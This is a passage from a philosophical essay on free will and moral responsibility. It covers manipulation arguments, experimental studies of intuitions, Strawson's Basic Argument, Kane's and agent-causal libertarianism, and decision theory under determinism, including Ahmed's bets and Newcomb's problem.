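But a compatibilist doesn't need to treat all these people alike. Fischer denies that Plum is responsible in the button case but thinks Plum can be responsible if the neuroscientists only programmed him at birth. Fischer thinks a sudden intervention can stop Plum's reasoning from being his own in the way responsibility requires.

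Pereboom replies that people still own their reasoning when bad news puts them in a worse mood, so Plum should still own his after the neuroscientists press the button. In Pereboom's example, they induce exactly 15 units of selfishness, the minimum that will guarantee the murder. If Plum had just heard about a generous pay rise, they would have needed 16, and 15 would not have led him to kill.

This refinement makes it easier to say that Plum's reasoning is his own, but it also makes the button more like the ordinary influences we don't accept as excuses for murder. Pereboom expects that some readers' intuitions may waver here, and responds by stressing that the neuroscientists calculated correctly that 15 units would guarantee the murder. But this draws attention back to what the neuroscientists knew and intended, which he thinks doesn't matter.

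In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff gives a stronger soft-line reply. He argues that when another agent's direct manipulation is part of the process that leads to Plum's decision, that process isn't an exercise of Plum's intentional agency. If he is right, the button case is a bad model for ordinary action. His argument is less useful against the case of Diana, whose work ends before Ernie exists.

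Stephen Kearns states the general difficulty as a dilemma. If manipulation itself removes responsibility, it is a relevant difference between Plum and ordinary determined people. If it doesn't, Pereboom should be able to find a determined person whom nobody has manipulated but who still seems blameless. Pereboom can answer that the manipulation makes it easier to notice something that is also true of ordinary determined people. His example of a machine built by chance is meant to show this, though the machine still alters Plum's brain in a very unusual way.

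Manipulation cases are also a problem for libertarians. Suppose psychologists treat a woman named Paru as they treated Sally, but in a world without determinism. Until the last moment, she could kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin, or pass out. She kills Peter. Paru seems no more blameworthy than Sally, so determinism can't be what excuses her. But De Marco and Cyr think it is hard to construct a similar version of Ernie, one who has everything libertarians ask for and still seems innocent. Diana's story may therefore be a better argument for incompatibilism than the stories in which someone alters a person's mind overnight.

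### Running the cases backwards

A hard-line reply denies that the manipulated agent is clearly innocent. Michael McKenna accepts Pereboom's claim that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, but he starts with the ordinary determined Plum. He argues that someone undecided about compatibilism should say it is unclear whether this Plum is responsible. If nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, it must also be unclear whether Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom's first premise, that Plum is not responsible in that case, is then unjustified. A convinced compatibilist can go further and conclude that Plum is responsible in all four cases.

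Pereboom answers that an undecided person may regard the inquiry as closed or may still be looking for examples that would settle it. For someone who is still looking, the button case may be such an example. This is a fair reply, but the ordinary case could equally well change that person's mind about the button case. Spitzley (2015) argues that Pereboom has probably misidentified the source of our intuitions because he ignores influences such as the order in which we meet the cases.

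McKenna also doubts that our intuitions about such strange situations are reliable, since they developed alongside ordinary practices of praise and blame. Having a child or undergoing a religious conversion sometimes changes people's values suddenly, without their foreseeing or controlling it, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. But new parents usually keep many of their old values, whereas the psychologists erased all of Sally's values that conflicted with Chuck's.

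Sally is therefore the hardest case for a hard-liner, who has to say that she deserves blame for killing George. McKenna tries to make this easier to accept by saying that she can be responsible only for the killing, while Chuck can also be responsible for the character that led to his killings.

Patrick Todd thinks incompatibilists have tried to show more than they need to. In his view, if Ernie is even somewhat less blameworthy because of what Diana did, then determinism also reduces blame, and compatibilism is false. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney have each replied that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame but deny that it removes it.

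### How people judge manipulated agents

Since the first premise of these arguments relies on intuition, psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people share it. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who calmly decides to kill Mrs White and wholeheartedly approves afterwards. Half read that Dr Z had raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The other half read that Dr Z had planned this, but another family adopted Bill and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36% of the first group agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% of the second.

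Sripada also asked participants whether Bill had false or limited information, and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside". People who thought Dr Z had harmed Bill in these ways tended to deny that he was free. In a statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation on judgments of free will. Sripada then gave the manipulation story to another 120 people, adding that Bill knew right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said Bill acted of his own free will. Sripada concluded that people respond to psychological damage, as compatibilists would hope, rather than to Bill's lack of ultimate control.

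Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, objected that one of Sripada's statements about the "real Bill" added that he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who agree with this may mean that Bill's action came from outside him, which is what worries incompatibilists. Björnsson removed such wording and repeated the study with 361 people, 301 of whom passed his checks. This time, beliefs about Bill's information and his deep self left 43% of the effect of manipulation unexplained. The data also better fit the idea that people first see Bill as unfree, or as subject to outside control, and then decide that the killing doesn't reflect his real self.

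Cova replies that imprecise questions could leave an effect like this even if beliefs about the deep self fully explained people's judgments. Other research has found that people readily believe others are good deep down. Cova therefore predicted that manipulation would matter less if Dr Z had raised Bill to save Mrs White, and reports that a pilot study supported this. He then tested stories like Ernie's, and concludes that people's intuitions about them don't support the zygote argument.

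Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's own cases in 2013. According to Cova, once Feltz controlled for the manipulators' intentions, participants tended to hold the manipulated agent responsible. This suggests that the manipulators' intentions affect these judgments, but Latham and Tierney's *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports an unpublished study by Björnsson in which an infection reduced judgments of responsibility as much as a human manipulator did.

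Latham and Tierney noticed that Plum is the only person in his world who is manipulated, whereas determinism applies to everyone. They wrote four stories about a woman, Katie, who kills a Mr Plum. Her behaviour was determined either by her upbringing or by the past and the laws of nature, and this was true either of her alone or of everyone. Of the 400 people they recruited, 273 passed the comprehension checks.

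| What determines behaviour, and whose | Agreed that Katie killed of her own free will | Agreed that she was morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing, only Katie's | 54% | 76% |
| Upbringing, everyone's | 93% | 90% |
| Past and laws, only Katie's | 44% | 62% |
| Past and laws, everyone's | 78% | 92% |

Participants' judgements of Katie did not differ significantly whether upbringing or the laws of nature determined her behaviour, which fits Pereboom's claim that the two are alike. But most participants thought she was responsible in every story, and they were more inclined to excuse her when she was the only one affected. Latham and Tierney infer that Plum seems innocent partly because he has been singled out.

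This may explain people's judgments without justifying them. If the neuroscientists' button excuses Plum, it would be odd if they could make him guilty by pressing a similar button for everyone else. Still, Pereboom's argument relies on the claim that being determined best explains why Plum seems blameless, and these results give some support to a rival explanation.

The experiments can't settle whether Plum deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about it. Some participants may have meant only that it is useful to hold Bill or Katie responsible, although Björnsson did ask whether Bill deserved to be punished. People also may not have a settled view. Sam Murray writes in a comment on the 2025 blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that he and two colleagues found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism.

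The results make it hard for Pereboom to treat Plum's innocence as common ground, at least once people understand that Plum's mind is working properly. Pereboom calls his argument "not rationally coercive" and says that a compatibilist with the opposite intuition isn't irrational.

### Responsible for being who one is

Even if Ernie is innocent, determinism may not be the reason. Mickelson proposes that Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself and luck determined what kind of person he became. That would be true of people in any world, deterministic or not. On this explanation, Diana's story supports impossibilism rather than incompatibilism.

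Galen Strawson defends this kind of view with what he calls the Basic Argument, best known from a 1994 paper. It runs roughly as follows.

1. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that led to the action.
3. To be responsible for being that way, the person must have chosen to be that way.
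4. The person made that choice because of how he or she was at the time, and must be responsible for that too.
5. This requires an endless series of earlier choices, which nobody can have made. So nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Chuck comes closer than most people to having chosen his own character, because he set out to become wholehearted about cruelty. But he did so because he already enjoyed torturing animals and wanted to enjoy it without reservations. To be ultimately responsible for his project, he would have to be responsible for having those preferences. If he chose them, he did so because of earlier preferences. Eventually we reach preferences he had as a small child and didn't choose.

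None of this requires determinism. Suppose nothing determined whether the young Chuck would embrace his cruelty or fight it. If he chose because of his preferences, he still needs to be responsible for them. If nothing about him explains why he went one way, his choice seems to have been luck. Adding chance at an earlier stage only changes which preferences he happens to start with.

Compatibilists usually reject step 2. A novelist can be the author of a book without having invented its language, and perhaps people can likewise be responsible for what they do with a character they didn't make. Strawson allows for more modest kinds of responsibility, but thinks it impossible to have the kind that would make it fair for God to send some people to heaven and others to hell. A compatibilist may be happy to give up that kind, but then has to explain how Chuck can deserve any blame if he had no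 say in where he started. Anyone who excuses Plum because neuroscientists programmed him at birth has already gone some way towards accepting step 2.

A libertarian who follows Chisholm can reject step 1 and say that people decide which reasons to act on, whatever their character. Strawson would answer that they must have some basis for preferring one reason to another, and would then have to be responsible for that basis.

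Spinoza's argument against free will also involves an endless series, but his is a series of finite causes that soon leads outside the person, to parents, teachers and the weather. He thought this series really was infinite. Strawson's is a series of a person's own choices about how to be, and he argues that nobody could complete it. Someone who thinks that some events have no determining cause can dismiss Spinoza's argument, but would still have to answer Strawson's, which doesn't assume determinism.

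Spinoza's premise fits well with Pereboom's comparisons. Something outside Plum determines his decision in all four cases, just as a hand sets the thinking stone in motion, and Spinoza doesn't think it matters whether the outside cause has a plan. But he doesn't infer that everyone is equally unfree, since outside causes can also lead people to the understanding that makes them freer. If the neuroscientists had pressed a different button that started Plum thinking clearly about his selfishness, Spinoza would have had no obvious reason to deny that it made him freer.

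## The businesswoman who stops to help: would an undetermined choice be freer?

If determinism is what excuses Professor Plum, people might still be responsible for undetermined choices. Such choices can look like accidents, but the libertarian Robert Kane has argued for decades that they needn't be. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) describes a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She thinks she ought to stop and get help, but she also badly wants to reach the meeting and make a sale.

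### Two efforts at once

Kane begins with what he calls ultimate responsibility. If the woman's character and motives guarantee that she stops, she is ultimately responsible for stopping only if she is partly responsible for them. Strawson used a similar demand to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Kane avoids an endless series of earlier acts by holding that some of them had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls these self-forming actions and thinks they happen when people are in serious conflict with themselves.

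His account of the woman's choice goes roughly like this.

1. Her conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons.
2. One network of neurons takes in her moral reasons and works towards a choice to stop. Another takes in her ambitions and works towards a choice to go on.
3. The networks are connected, so each produces noise that hinders the other.
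4. She chooses when one of them reaches a threshold of activity. Nothing beforehand determined which one it would be.
5. Either way, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons that she endorses at that moment.
6. In choosing, she also comes to want more strongly to act on those reasons, then and later. Her character changes a little.

After enough choices of this kind, she may become someone who could not walk past an assault. Kane would still say she stops of her own free will, because she helped make herself that way.

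Kane supports step 5 with simpler cases. Suppose you are working on a mathematical problem while undetermined noise in your brain distracts you. If you solve it anyway, you are still the one who solved it, even though you might have failed. Or suppose a man swings his arm down to smash his wife's glass table, and chance events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, blaming chance would be a poor excuse.

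### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen is a libertarian too, but he doubts that anyone has explained how an undetermined choice could be up to the person who makes it. He imagines Alice, who has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and whose choice nothing determines. After she chooses, God returns the universe to exactly its earlier state and lets it run again, over and over. In a passage from 2000 that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* reproduces, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays. After a thousand, the totals are 493 and 508. (The original choice counts as well.)

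The share of truthful runs has gone from 52.5% to 49.3%, and it should now move very little. If every run has the same chance p of ending in the truth, the share after n runs will typically differ from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is one half, the standard deviation of the share of runs in which she stops to help is 5 percentage points after 101 runs, 1.6 after 1,001, and 0.05 after a million.

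Now God starts another run. Alice has the same character, reasons and worries as in all the others, and nothing about her shows whether she will lie this time. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who had watched this long would be convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. Alice made her original choice in the same conditions, so that choice must have been a matter of chance too, and it is hard to see how it was up to her. Van Inwagen still believes in free will, because he thinks moral responsibility requires it, and he concludes that free will is a mystery.

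The steady ratio makes the story vivid, but it may be a distraction. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, points out that a steady ratio is only one of three patterns the replays could show. If Alice told the truth every time, she would look determined, and if the ratio never settled, her choices would look at least as random as before. So it isn't obvious what pattern would persuade us that she was in control. Lara Buchak has objected that van Inwagen assumes, without argument, that an undetermined choice has a fixed probability, which the ratio would settle on.

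The difficulty remains even without a ratio. If the businesswoman stops in one run of her morning and walks on in another, nothing beforehand accounts for the difference, as with Barney, who stole the cake in one world and went bowling in another. Some libertarians, including Christopher Franklin, reply that her reasons account for her choice in each run, because they made it more likely and then caused it. A critic can accept that concern for the victim explains why she stopped, but still ask why that concern prevailed in one run and her ambition in the other.

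### Kane's reply and Mele's verdict

Kane admits that whether the woman stops depends on whether certain neurons fire, and that she doesn't control them. But the man who breaks the table doesn't control the neurons in his arm either, and nobody controls their actions neuron by neuron. Kane also grants that chance reduces control, but denies that it reduces responsibility when people succeed in what they are trying to do. He imagines three assassins who have a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of hitting their targets, depending on how steady their arms are. If all three succeed, it would be absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years respectively.

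These comparisons show that someone can be responsible for an outcome that might not have happened. But the assassins had all decided to kill, and chance affected only whether they succeeded, whereas in the woman's case it affects what she decides. Suppose a man posts two letters, one accepting a job and one refusing it, and a random fault in a sorting machine destroys one of them. He is responsible for sending the letter that arrives, but it wasn't up to him which one did. Kane can answer that the woman's noise comes from her own divided will. That makes both efforts hers, but it doesn't obviously give her any more control over which one succeeds. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* similarly argues that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free.

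The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* raises two further problems. First, it seems irrational to try to make two choices that one knows are incompatible. Second, the man is to blame for breaking the table partly because he was free in trying to break it, so Kane needs to explain what makes the woman's two efforts free. Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele have both made the second objection. Kane answers that her earlier free choices shaped her efforts, but that can't be true of the efforts behind her first free choice.

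Mele compares an undetermined decision to the spin of a tiny roulette wheel in the agent's head (quoted in Potter 2025, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*). More likely decisions get larger segments of the wheel, and when the ball lands in a segment, the agent makes that decision. Mele concludes in *Free Will and Luck* that Kane's theory does not remove the worry about luck, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

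Mele offers libertarians some help. People's past choices affect how likely they are to choose well now, so an adult may be partly responsible for those odds. People make their first free choices as small children, and they need to be only slightly responsible for them. If a boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, it would be harsh to give him no credit just because he might have snatched it. This is plausible about the boy, but if luck is a reason to doubt that adults are responsible, it seems to be a reason to doubt that children are even slightly responsible, and an adult's responsibility has to develop from the child's.

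Mele has also suggested putting the chance earlier. It might be undetermined whether the businesswoman remembers, as she looks into the alley, that a stranger once helped her sister. If she remembers, her judgment and her choice follow deterministically. She then has as much direct control over the choice as any determined person, since nobody controls which memories come to mind. But many incompatibilists will say that what she does isn't up to her if the memory settles it and she doesn't control whether the memory comes.

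### The person as the cause

Other libertarians follow Chisholm and say that the woman herself causes her choice, in a sense that doesn't reduce to events inside her causing it. On Timothy O'Connor's version of this view, she causes her own intention to stop. Her concern for the victim doesn't cause the intention, but it explains her decision because the intention is to stop in order to satisfy that concern. In Clarke's version, her reasons are causes too. Her concern makes it possible but not certain that she will decide to stop, and it is a law of nature that such a decision happens only if she also causes it.

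This gives the libertarian something that Kane's account seems to lack, an answer to the question of who settled the matter. But we can still compare two runs that are identical until she causes different decisions. Van Inwagen and Mele both think the luck objection applies here too. An agent-causalist will say that the runs differ only in how she uses her free will. That answer is consistent, but anyone who doubts that she controls which decision she causes won't find it informative.

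Many philosophers also find this kind of causation obscure. We say that water dissolves sugar, but most would explain this by events involving the molecules. Some philosophers now hold that things, rather than events, are the basic causes everywhere in nature. Agents would then not be a special kind of cause. But an electron might also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and nobody thinks that makes it free.

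### Choices and statistical laws

Pereboom accepts that agent causation is coherent, but thinks physics gives us good reason to believe it doesn't happen. If the woman walks into the alley, particles in her brain and legs have to move. Suppose the laws of physics give the movements involved in a certain kind of choice a probability of 0.32. Over 10,000 such occasions, those movements should occur about 3,200 times, typically give or take 47. A total of 3,700 would be practically impossible.

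According to the agent-causalist, however, people settle whether the movements occur, and the laws don't govern how they settle it. People may choose this way about 32% of the time, although nothing makes their choices conform to the physical probability. Pereboom calls that a wild coincidence. If their choices instead depart from the predicted figure, scientists should be able to find human bodies that don't obey the statistical laws that hold elsewhere. He thinks we have no evidence of this. The problem is worse if the laws are deterministic, since a single free choice could depart from them.

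Spinoza's complaint about people who treat a human being as a dominion within a dominion applies here too, even without determinism. Under a probabilistic law, no single choice can break the order of nature, just as a radium atom breaks no law by lasting 10,000 years. But a long series of choices could differ so much from the predicted frequency that we would have to conclude the law didn't apply to them.

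Clarke's version of agent causation suggests one reply. If it is a law that such decisions happen only when the person also causes them, then the 32% figure already reflects what people and their reasons do together, and there is no coincidence to explain. But then the agent's contribution makes no difference that anyone could detect, and it is less clear in what sense the laws leave the choice to her.

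Pereboom's challenge would still apply if the probability varied between occasions because people change their own odds as they learn and form habits. If the probabilities were p₁, p₂ and so on, the total expected under the laws would be their sum, and Pereboom could ask why free choices should add up to that. To avoid this challenge, the libertarian has to say that some choices have no physical probability at all.

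*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) argues that Pereboom's reasoning works for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. It is true that a frequency can be stable without anyone aiming at it. The number of weddings in a country may vary little from year to year, though the couples don't consult one another. But if physics determined a number of weddings independently of what couples wanted, we would still need to explain why the couples' choices matched it.

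### Mitchell's organisms

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, defends undetermined choice from biology in his 2023 book *Free Agents*. He calls agency "the defining feature of life itself" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book). Even single-celled organisms gather information about their surroundings and act on it, for instance by moving towards food. In Mitchell's view, nervous systems evolved to let animals do this in more complicated ways, for reasons that belong to the whole organism rather than its parts. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight conditions for an organism to be a cause in its own right, including that its low-level physics is indeterministic.

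Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that the universe is not deterministic. Their account needs this condition because, if the particles fixed everything, the way an organism is organised would have nothing left to determine. They hold that physical states are always slightly indefinite, and that in chaotic systems such as brains this leaves several futures open nearly all the time. They reject the usual picture, in which occasional quantum events disturb an otherwise deterministic world. Their argument assumes that interactions such as measurements produce one outcome at random, which defenders of Everett's or Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics deny.

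Potter applies this picture to luck. The businesswoman has to work out what matters to her when she reaches the alley, because she could not have stored the odds for every situation she might meet. She therefore doesn't arrive with a 70% chance of stopping already in her head. On a common model of such decisions, evidence for each option builds up noisily in the brain until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, which the brain can raise or lower depending on how urgent the decision is. A replay would go somewhat differently, but Potter sees no reason to expect a fixed ratio of outcomes across replays, and thinks a process can be noisy and still be under a person's control.

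This is a good description of deliberation, and it answers the worry that a stray atom might make us do something pointless. It is less successful as an argument that choices lack objective probabilities. The laws of physics can assign probabilities to what the woman's brain will do next even if her brain contains no list of them, just as a coin can have a chance of landing heads without containing a record of it.

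In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the philosopher Philip Goff makes a related objection. He imagines that physics gives him a 90% chance of watering Susan, his dragon tree. If someone made a million exact duplicates of him at that moment, about 900,000 would water her, and so would about 900,000 of a second million. Goff thinks this constrains him as much as a deterministic law would, since such a law just sets the probability at 1. He suggests that Mitchell should instead say that physical laws describe what happens when no other causes interfere. An organism could then depart from the predicted frequency without contradicting physics. This would also help the agent-causalist answer Pereboom, by accepting the departures that Pereboom says we have no evidence for.

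*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) makes a different criticism, pointing out that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, an organism gains control by limiting the randomness in its parts. It then seems odd to credit the randomness with making the organism more responsible. Potter and Mitchell can reply that the randomness provides the openness and the organism provides the control. But a compatibilist can accept everything they say about control and still doubt that the openness makes anyone freer.

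Mitchell has also replied to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks that beliefs, desires and other mental states completely determine what a person does. Mitchell says there is no evidence for this. *A naturalistic argument against libertarian free will scepticism* (2026) goes further and argues that natural selection would favour creatures that could settle what was not already settled. Unpredictability can help a hare escape a fox, but the hare needs to be unpredictable only to the fox, and a deterministic but chaotic process in its brain would achieve that just as well.

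### What the brain would have to be like

These theories make different demands on the brain, in addition to the general requirement that determinism be false.

| View | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Kane's two efforts | During serious inner conflict, undetermined events affect which of two competing neural processes reaches its threshold, and both processes are the person's own trying |
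| Mele's early chance | Undetermined events affect which thoughts come to mind. The decision may then follow deterministically |
| O'Connor's and Clarke's agent causation | The state of the brain leaves the decision open until the person makes it, and the person's causing it is something more than neurons causing it |
| Mitchell's organisms | Low-level physics leaves several courses of action open most of the time, and the organisation of the whole animal helps to settle which one it takes |

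Nobody knows whether any of these conditions holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence either way about whether there is indeterminism in the right places. Neurons are noisy, but their noise, like the noise in Schurger's model, need not be undetermined. Potter adds that, in mammals at least, there is no evidence that decisions are generally sensitive to the firing of a single neuron. This is a problem for the idea that one quantum event could tip the businesswoman's choice, though Kane could still appeal to the combined effect of many. Finding such an effect would show that her choice was open, but not that she, rather than chance, had settled it.

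## A bet on the past: can someone who accepts determinism deliberate?

In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero reports an argument about someone who is ill. The Greeks called the argument lazy because anyone who followed it would do nothing.

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
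3. You are fated either to recover or not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate. He answered the argument by saying that some events are fated together. Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody wrestles alone. In the same way, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. In that case the first premise is false, because you would not have recovered without the doctor.

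This answers the lazy argument well, but it shows only that calling a doctor can help. A patient who accepts it may still think he is already fated to call or not to call, and wonder what is left for him to decide.

### Two doors

Van Inwagen thinks that a patient who believes this and deliberates anyway has inconsistent beliefs. He argued in *An Essay on Free Will* that anyone who deliberates about whether to do something shows a belief that they can do it and can also refrain. His example is a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. According to van Inwagen, the man can deliberate about which door to try, but not about which door to leave by.

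If deliberating requires believing that one has alternatives, a compatibilist who thinks determined people can do otherwise can deliberate without contradiction. But someone like Spinoza, who denied that people have alternatives and still advised them on how to live, would contradict himself whenever he decided what to do.

Pereboom sets weaker conditions on deliberation than van Inwagen does. On his view, a person deliberating must be uncertain which option she will take, and must believe of each option that she would take it if she judged it best. The man in the room doesn't believe this about either door, because either may be locked. A woman choosing between soup and salad can believe it about both, even if her choice is determined. If the past settles what she orders, it does so through her deliberation, so she has a reason to deliberate well. Tomis Kapitan defended a similar view in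 the 1980s.

Van Inwagen could answer that the woman is still like the man facing the locked door, because she believes that the past rules out one of the two judgments she might reach, though she doesn't know which. But the locked door would stop the man if he decided to go through it, whereas nothing will stop the woman from acting on her decision. Pereboom's conditions seem to be enough for ordinary choices like hers. It is harder to say what a determinist should decide when the outcome depends on what the past has determined her to do.

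### Suzie's choice

In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2010) imagines that Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P and that she must take one of them. P is true if the way the world was in the past causes her to take Bet 2 now, and false if it doesn't. Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to take either bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
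|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whichever way the past was. If she gives P a probability of p, the expected values in dollars are:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

But Suzie can work out the result of each bet before she chooses. If she takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

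According to causal decision theory, people should choose the option whose effects they can expect to be best, which is Bet 1. According to evidential decision theory, they should choose the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out, which is Bet 2. The two theories usually agree. Both imply that a sick man should call a doctor, because the call will help cure him and is also a sign that he will get better.

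Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that usually get the million.

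Many philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and regard it as a reason to accept causal decision theory. Ahmed thinks Suzie's case shows that the theory is false. He reports that everyone he has asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. Unlike Newcomb's problem, Suzie's case requires no amazing predictor, only a person who believes in both determinism and free choice, as many philosophers do.

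He adds that Suzie could win Bet 1 only if she took it even though the past and the actual laws determined her to take Bet 2. Taking it is therefore like betting $1 at ten to one that something will break the laws of nature, when she is certain that nothing will. A bookmaker who repeated the offer could take a dollar from her every time.

A causal decision theorist might answer that the case refutes the combination of determinism and free choice, rather than causal decision theory. Ahmed replies that statistical laws raise the same problem. Suppose that, given the laws, a past state Q has a probability of 20% if Suzie takes the first of two new bets and 80% if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if it didn't, while the second wins $1 or loses $3 on the same conditions. The first is $2 better whether or not Q obtained, but people who take it lose 20 cents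 on average, while those who take the second gain 20 cents. So a libertarian who believes that the past influences her choices without determining them may face the same conflict.

### How to settle the bet

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz doubts that people who prefer Bet 2 understand the case as Ahmed's argument requires. If P says only that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, so causal decision theory also recommends Bet 2. It does the same if Billy decides who won by checking which bet she took, because the payment then depends on her action and not on the past.

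Ahmed avoids the first problem with a stricter version, in which P depends only on the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is true if that state and the actual laws together determine that Suzie will take Bet 2, so it would still have been true if she had taken Bet 1 contrary to those laws. Schwarz thinks this makes P like the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards Bet 1, though he says his intuitions are weak.

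Schwarz's point weakens the evidence from seminars and pubs, since people who hear the case quickly may imagine one of the easier versions. But it doesn't fully explain away the preference for Bet 2, because Suzie can understand the strict version and still know that she will lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1.

### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, denies that cases like this are real decisions. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) quotes his comment that, whatever the agent does, "she could not have done otherwise, and perforce, could not have done better". On this view, Suzie can only try to find out which bet she will take, and causal decision theory can't give her bad advice because she has nothing to decide.

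Joyce doesn't think determinism turns every choice into a mere prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can ask how likely it is to rain and ignore what the past and the laws imply about her own choice. Suzie can't ignore what they imply about hers, because her winnings depend on it.

Sandgren and Williamson reply that it would be strange if caring about such facts could stop a person from having a choice. Suzie doesn't know which bet she will take, so she can treat both as open. She also meets Pereboom's conditions, since she would take whichever bet she judged better.

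They add that people in her position may need advice. Suppose two kinds of past would each make a person take a certain bet. The bet loses $100 if the past was of the first kind and wins $200 if it was of the second. The alternative bet can't lose. Barbara is almost sure that the past was of the losing kind, and Ian is almost sure that it was of the winning kind. It seems obvious that Barbara should refuse the bet and Ian should take it, but if neither has a decision to make, we can't give them that advice.

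In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes a worse consequence for someone who is almost certain of determinism. She can bet on determinism, which pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, which loses her $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she faces a real decision only when determinism is false, Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that she should consider only that possibility. She would then bet against determinism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

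### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds a related case of Ahmed's more troubling than Suzie's. You have strong evidence that a deterministic theory, S, correctly states the laws of nature. Raising your hand affirms S, and lowering it denies S. You want only to tell the truth, so you should obviously raise your hand. But many causal decision theorists use Lewis's account of counterfactuals to work out what an action would lead to. That account keeps the past fixed and allows a small breach of the actual laws. Two kinds of past are then relevant.

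- Suppose the past and S together entail that you raise your hand. If you lowered it, S would be false, so your denial would certainly be true. If you raise it, you will probably affirm a truth, but S might be false.
- Suppose they entail that you lower your hand. If you raised it, S would be false, so you would certainly affirm a falsehood. If you lower it, you will probably deny a truth, but there is a small chance that S is false and your denial is true.

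Lowering your hand is better in both cases, so the theory advises you to deny laws that you have good reason to believe.

The obvious remedy is to keep the laws fixed and let the past differ, as Dorr does. Schwarz says this gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases. But Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an example in which this remedy fails. You are certain that the universe began in a particular state, c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't, while Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. You should clearly take A. But if you do, then on Dorr's view the universe would have begun differently if you had taken B, so B would have paid $11. If you take B instead, A would have paid nothing, for the same reason. Causal decision theory therefore favours B.

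As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, we can't keep both the past and the laws fixed while we imagine a different choice. Gallow thinks we can keep each fixed separately, because your choice has no causal influence on either. On this view, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken. Also, if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. These claims seem to imply that you would have made the same choice after all, but Gallow rejects the rule of logic that would let us combine them.

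Gallow's theory doesn't settle what to do when a single bet's payout depends on whether the universe began in state c *and* nothing ever breaks its laws. He isn't sure that this combination is beyond your control, even though each part is beyond your control separately. He appeals to McKay and Johnson's untossed coin, the counterexample to van Inwagen's original rule beta.

Others would change the theory of counterfactuals differently. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest adding impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but the person acts differently. In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) argues that the problem arises because the classic theory ignores how a counterfactual's meaning changes with context. Adam Elga is less hopeful, arguing in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a wide range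 of theories can't recommend affirming the laws and also recommend taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem that involves the same laws.

### Ignoring impossible winnings

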